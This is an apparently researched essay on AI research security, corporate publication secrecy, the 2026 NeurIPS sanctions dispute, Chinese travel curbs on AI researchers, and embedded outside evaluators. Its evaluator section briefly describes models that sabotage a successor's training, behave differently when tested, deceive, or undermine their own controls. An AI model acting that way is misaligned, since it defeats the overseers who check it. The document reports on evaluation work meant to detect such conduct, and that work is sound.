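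Later research security rules, which are meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting research, add duties for researchers and universities but mostly do not restrict publication. Donald Trump issued the main one, the memorandum NSPM-33, in the last week of his first term.

| Rule | Main duties |
|---|---|
| NSPM-33, January 2021 | Grant applicants disclose their jobs and funding, including foreign ones. Universities that get over $50 million a year in federal science funding run a research security programme. |
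| CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | Applicants take security training and certify that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme. Universities with National Science Foundation grants report support of $50,000 or more from China and other countries of concern. |
| White House guidelines, July 2024 | University programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, security training and export controls. |

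A professor who wants a federal grant to study why language models make mistakes now has to list every position and source of support, complete research security training, and may have to report trips abroad to the university. The professor doesn't need government approval to publish the resulting paper. The standard forms can also protect honest applicants, since unclear disclosure rules were one reason several prosecutions under the China Initiative failed.

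The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of this research, asked JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, how worried it should be. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) accepted that some Chinese conduct was a real problem but found its scale poorly defined. It emphasised the value of foreign talent and the significant harm that new limits on access would do. JASON wanted universities to treat a hidden foreign commitment as a breach of research integrity and advised against creating a middle category between open and classified research.

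The CHIPS and Science Act then required NSF to look at sensitive research areas, so NSF commissioned a second report. JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) includes an appendix on whether NSF could use a category of sensitive but unclassified information to control fundamental research. JASON recommended assessing risks project by project, according to Research Professional News' *National Science Foundation told it should assess research risks on project-by-project basis*, and warned that researchers were less aware of security than they should be.

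In slides published by COGR, an association of research universities, JASON reaffirmed its 2019 findings and argued that openness often benefits national security overall. But JASON also noted that the distance between academic research and its applications is shrinking. This is especially true in AI, where a company can put a new training method into a product within months of reading the paper. That makes the 1985 distinction between fundamental research and industrial development harder to apply there.

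### Why AI companies publish less

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every competitor was free to build on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

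In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind was also holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. At the pace of improvement that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, six months of progress in methods cuts the computing needed for a given result by about 40 percent, so the delay could be worth a lot to Google.

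According to one employee, DeepMind had also stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

The limits on publication look mostly commercial. The six-month delay keeps a method from Chinese developers, but also from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it does nothing to stop a spy who already works at Google. Suppressing an unflattering comparison keeps nothing useful from a foreign government. A company worried mainly about spies would start by limiting which of its own employees could see the work, which some companies also do.

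Security and commercial motives for secrecy overlap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious people could use it, and some of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A training method that would help a competitor in San Francisco would also help one in Hangzhou. But companies have an incentive to describe commercial secrecy as security, because it sounds more public-spirited, and outsiders usually can't see the withheld paper to judge for themselves.

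### The dispute over NeurIPS

University researchers also depend on conferences, and in March 2026 one of the largest in AI briefly seemed to bar major Chinese companies. The NeurIPS foundation, based in San Diego, published a handbook on 23 March that ruled out submissions from institutions under American sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

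The China Computer Federation urged researchers to stay away unless NeurIPS changed the rule, and senior researchers resigned from their conference roles, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS backed down four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering many more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and apologised.

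Many news reports confused the lists. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* described a ban on everyone on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, including about 873 Chinese entities. That list is the narrower one and covers people and companies with whom Americans generally may not do business. Huawei and SMIC were on a different list, which restricts investment in their shares but doesn't stop anyone from reviewing their papers. According to The Transmitter, the corrected link leads to a Treasury page of sanctioned people and companies, so NeurIPS still excludes some institutions, as it did in earlier years.

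The apology did not end the dispute. On the day NeurIPS reversed course, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars to attend the conference and redirected the money, mainly to Chinese conferences (*Statement*, 2026). It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. The association still recognises the papers' academic influence if a Chinese scientific society has evaluated them fairly, an exception that many reports left out.

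A scientist who had helped run earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that many colleagues had decided not to submit papers because it might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Researchers who choose not to submit may be a minority. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reported that Chinese researchers still submitted more papers than anyone else to IJCAI, another international AI conference, even though the China Computer Federation had downgraded it in its rankings. Visa problems kept many of them from attending.

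NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris. The conference would lose a great deal if Chinese researchers left. In 2025, Tsinghua University replaced Google as its largest contributor. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every accepted paper and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco had become the main centres of the research.

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney studied 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that Chinese-American collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. Suspicion of espionage probably contributed to the decline, since the China Initiative had begun the year before, but so did visa restrictions and the pandemic. The share of joint papers can also fall because Chinese scientists publish more among themselves.

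Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at an American public university was wary of contact with Chinese colleagues in case it attracted scrutiny. Such caution protects no secrets, because all of the professor's research is public.

### China's limits on its own researchers

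The Chinese government has a similar fear about American companies. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States because they might leak data, have technology stolen or receive job offers, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Travel controls began at DeepSeek, and by May 2026 leading researchers at Alibaba and other private companies also needed official approval for foreign trips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

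These controls are informal, and the evidence for them comes from anonymous sources. Separately, a published regulation in force since 15 September 2026 lets officials stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Citizens who return after committing crimes abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years, as ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported.

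China's internet regulator said the regulation targeted people involved in cross-border illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. A Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, objected that it gave officials more discretion and "legalized" border practices that had lacked a legal basis, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Both could be right, because a rule aimed at lawbreakers can also affect ordinary travellers if officials decide what counts as a breach.

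Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. A travelling researcher has a strong reason to come home if their family stays behind. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised the report, noted that the requirement was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear how many families it covered.

American restrictions mostly keep foreigners away from sensitive work, while the Chinese ones keep China's own experts at home. Both make it harder for researchers to meet. DeepSeek and Alibaba give away the weights of many of their models, and China would have little reason to stop the people who trained those models from travelling if the weights contained everything of value. Chinese officials apparently think, as RAND's experts do, that much of the valuable knowledge is in researchers' heads.

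### What outside evaluators need to see

Secrecy is a particular problem for safety research, because outsiders can't check a company's claims about a model if they can't see how it was made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

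Someone evaluating a company's AI model needs earlier versions of the model, its full reasoning text, records of how employees use it and the chance to question staff. A spy would want much of this too, because it could show a rival how the company trains its models and how far ahead it is.

Evaluators and companies have tried to deal with this through confidential review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined companies' most capable internal models and their reasoning. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public version.

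In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some information.

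In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

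METR had also negotiated the right to disclose that its report had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than a report with undisclosed omissions, since readers know where they are relying on METR's word. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they can't see it. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

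OpenAI signed agreements in November with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators work in a secure space at the company and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

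OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the scheme fell short of Altman's pledge. Narrow access protects secrets better, but it also lets the company decide where evaluators look, and evaluators are most useful when they find problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement.

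Evaluators can also be targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators can limit this danger by working on a company's own equipment, so that a thief who breaks into METR's network won't find Anthropic's files there. They still remember what they have seen, as employees do. But six more people add little risk at a company where thousands already have some access, and their work gives the public its only independent look inside.

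### Secrecy, openness and China's open-weight models

Supporters of secrecy argue, as Aschenbrenner did, that it preserves a lead, which leaves time for safety work. They also argue that secrecy keeps dangerous abilities from spreading, since someone who learns how to train a model to find software flaws can use the method for attacks. Supporters of openness reply that ideas leak anyway, that more readers find errors sooner, and that good researchers go where they can publish.

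OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. A little over four months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained. OpenAI's secrecy therefore protected its general approach for no longer than that, because once DeepSeek had published, even companies that had made no effort to discover the approach could use it.

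In April 2026 DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This was DeepSeek's assessment of its own work, though a company has little reason to admit being behind at all. A gap that small, after years of tighter secrecy, suggests that secrecy has not preserved a long lead. Secrecy may still have preserved a short lead, since the gap might have been smaller without it. It is also unclear from the gap whether Chinese companies caught up through their own research, distillation, published papers or theft.

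The case for keeping dangerous abilities secret depends on how much defenders can do with a few months' delay. Software companies can use that time to find and fix many of the flaws that a new model could exploit. Preparing for a new biological threat can take years, so a six-month delay would help much less. Once a developer publishes the weights of such a model, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of very dangerous models, but it applies equally to Chinese and American developers, and one careless release in any country could undo the precautions of every other developer.

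R1 also supports the claim that openness exposes errors. Within about two months of its release, Zichen Liu and colleagues in Singapore showed that the published training formula had a bias that made wrong answers longer, and they proposed a correction. If DeepSeek had kept the formula secret, only its own staff could have found the flaw.

The evidence on whether limits on publishing drive researchers away is more mixed. A former DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish could end a research career. Yet many leading scientists have moved to companies that publish little, where they get high pay and far more computing power than a university can offer. The freedom to publish probably matters more to students and academics, who need publications to get their next job.

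DeepSeek succeeded while publishing openly, but OpenAI or Google might not gain by doing the same. A developer that is behind gains users and a reputation by publishing, and it loses less than a leader would because the leaders already know most of what it has found. American companies could still be more open about safety without giving up much of their lead. A method for detecting deception in a model, for example, helps every developer and seldom makes a rival's model more capable. Safety findings that also reveal how a model was trained are more difficult to handle, but evaluators with inside access could help decide which details to remove.
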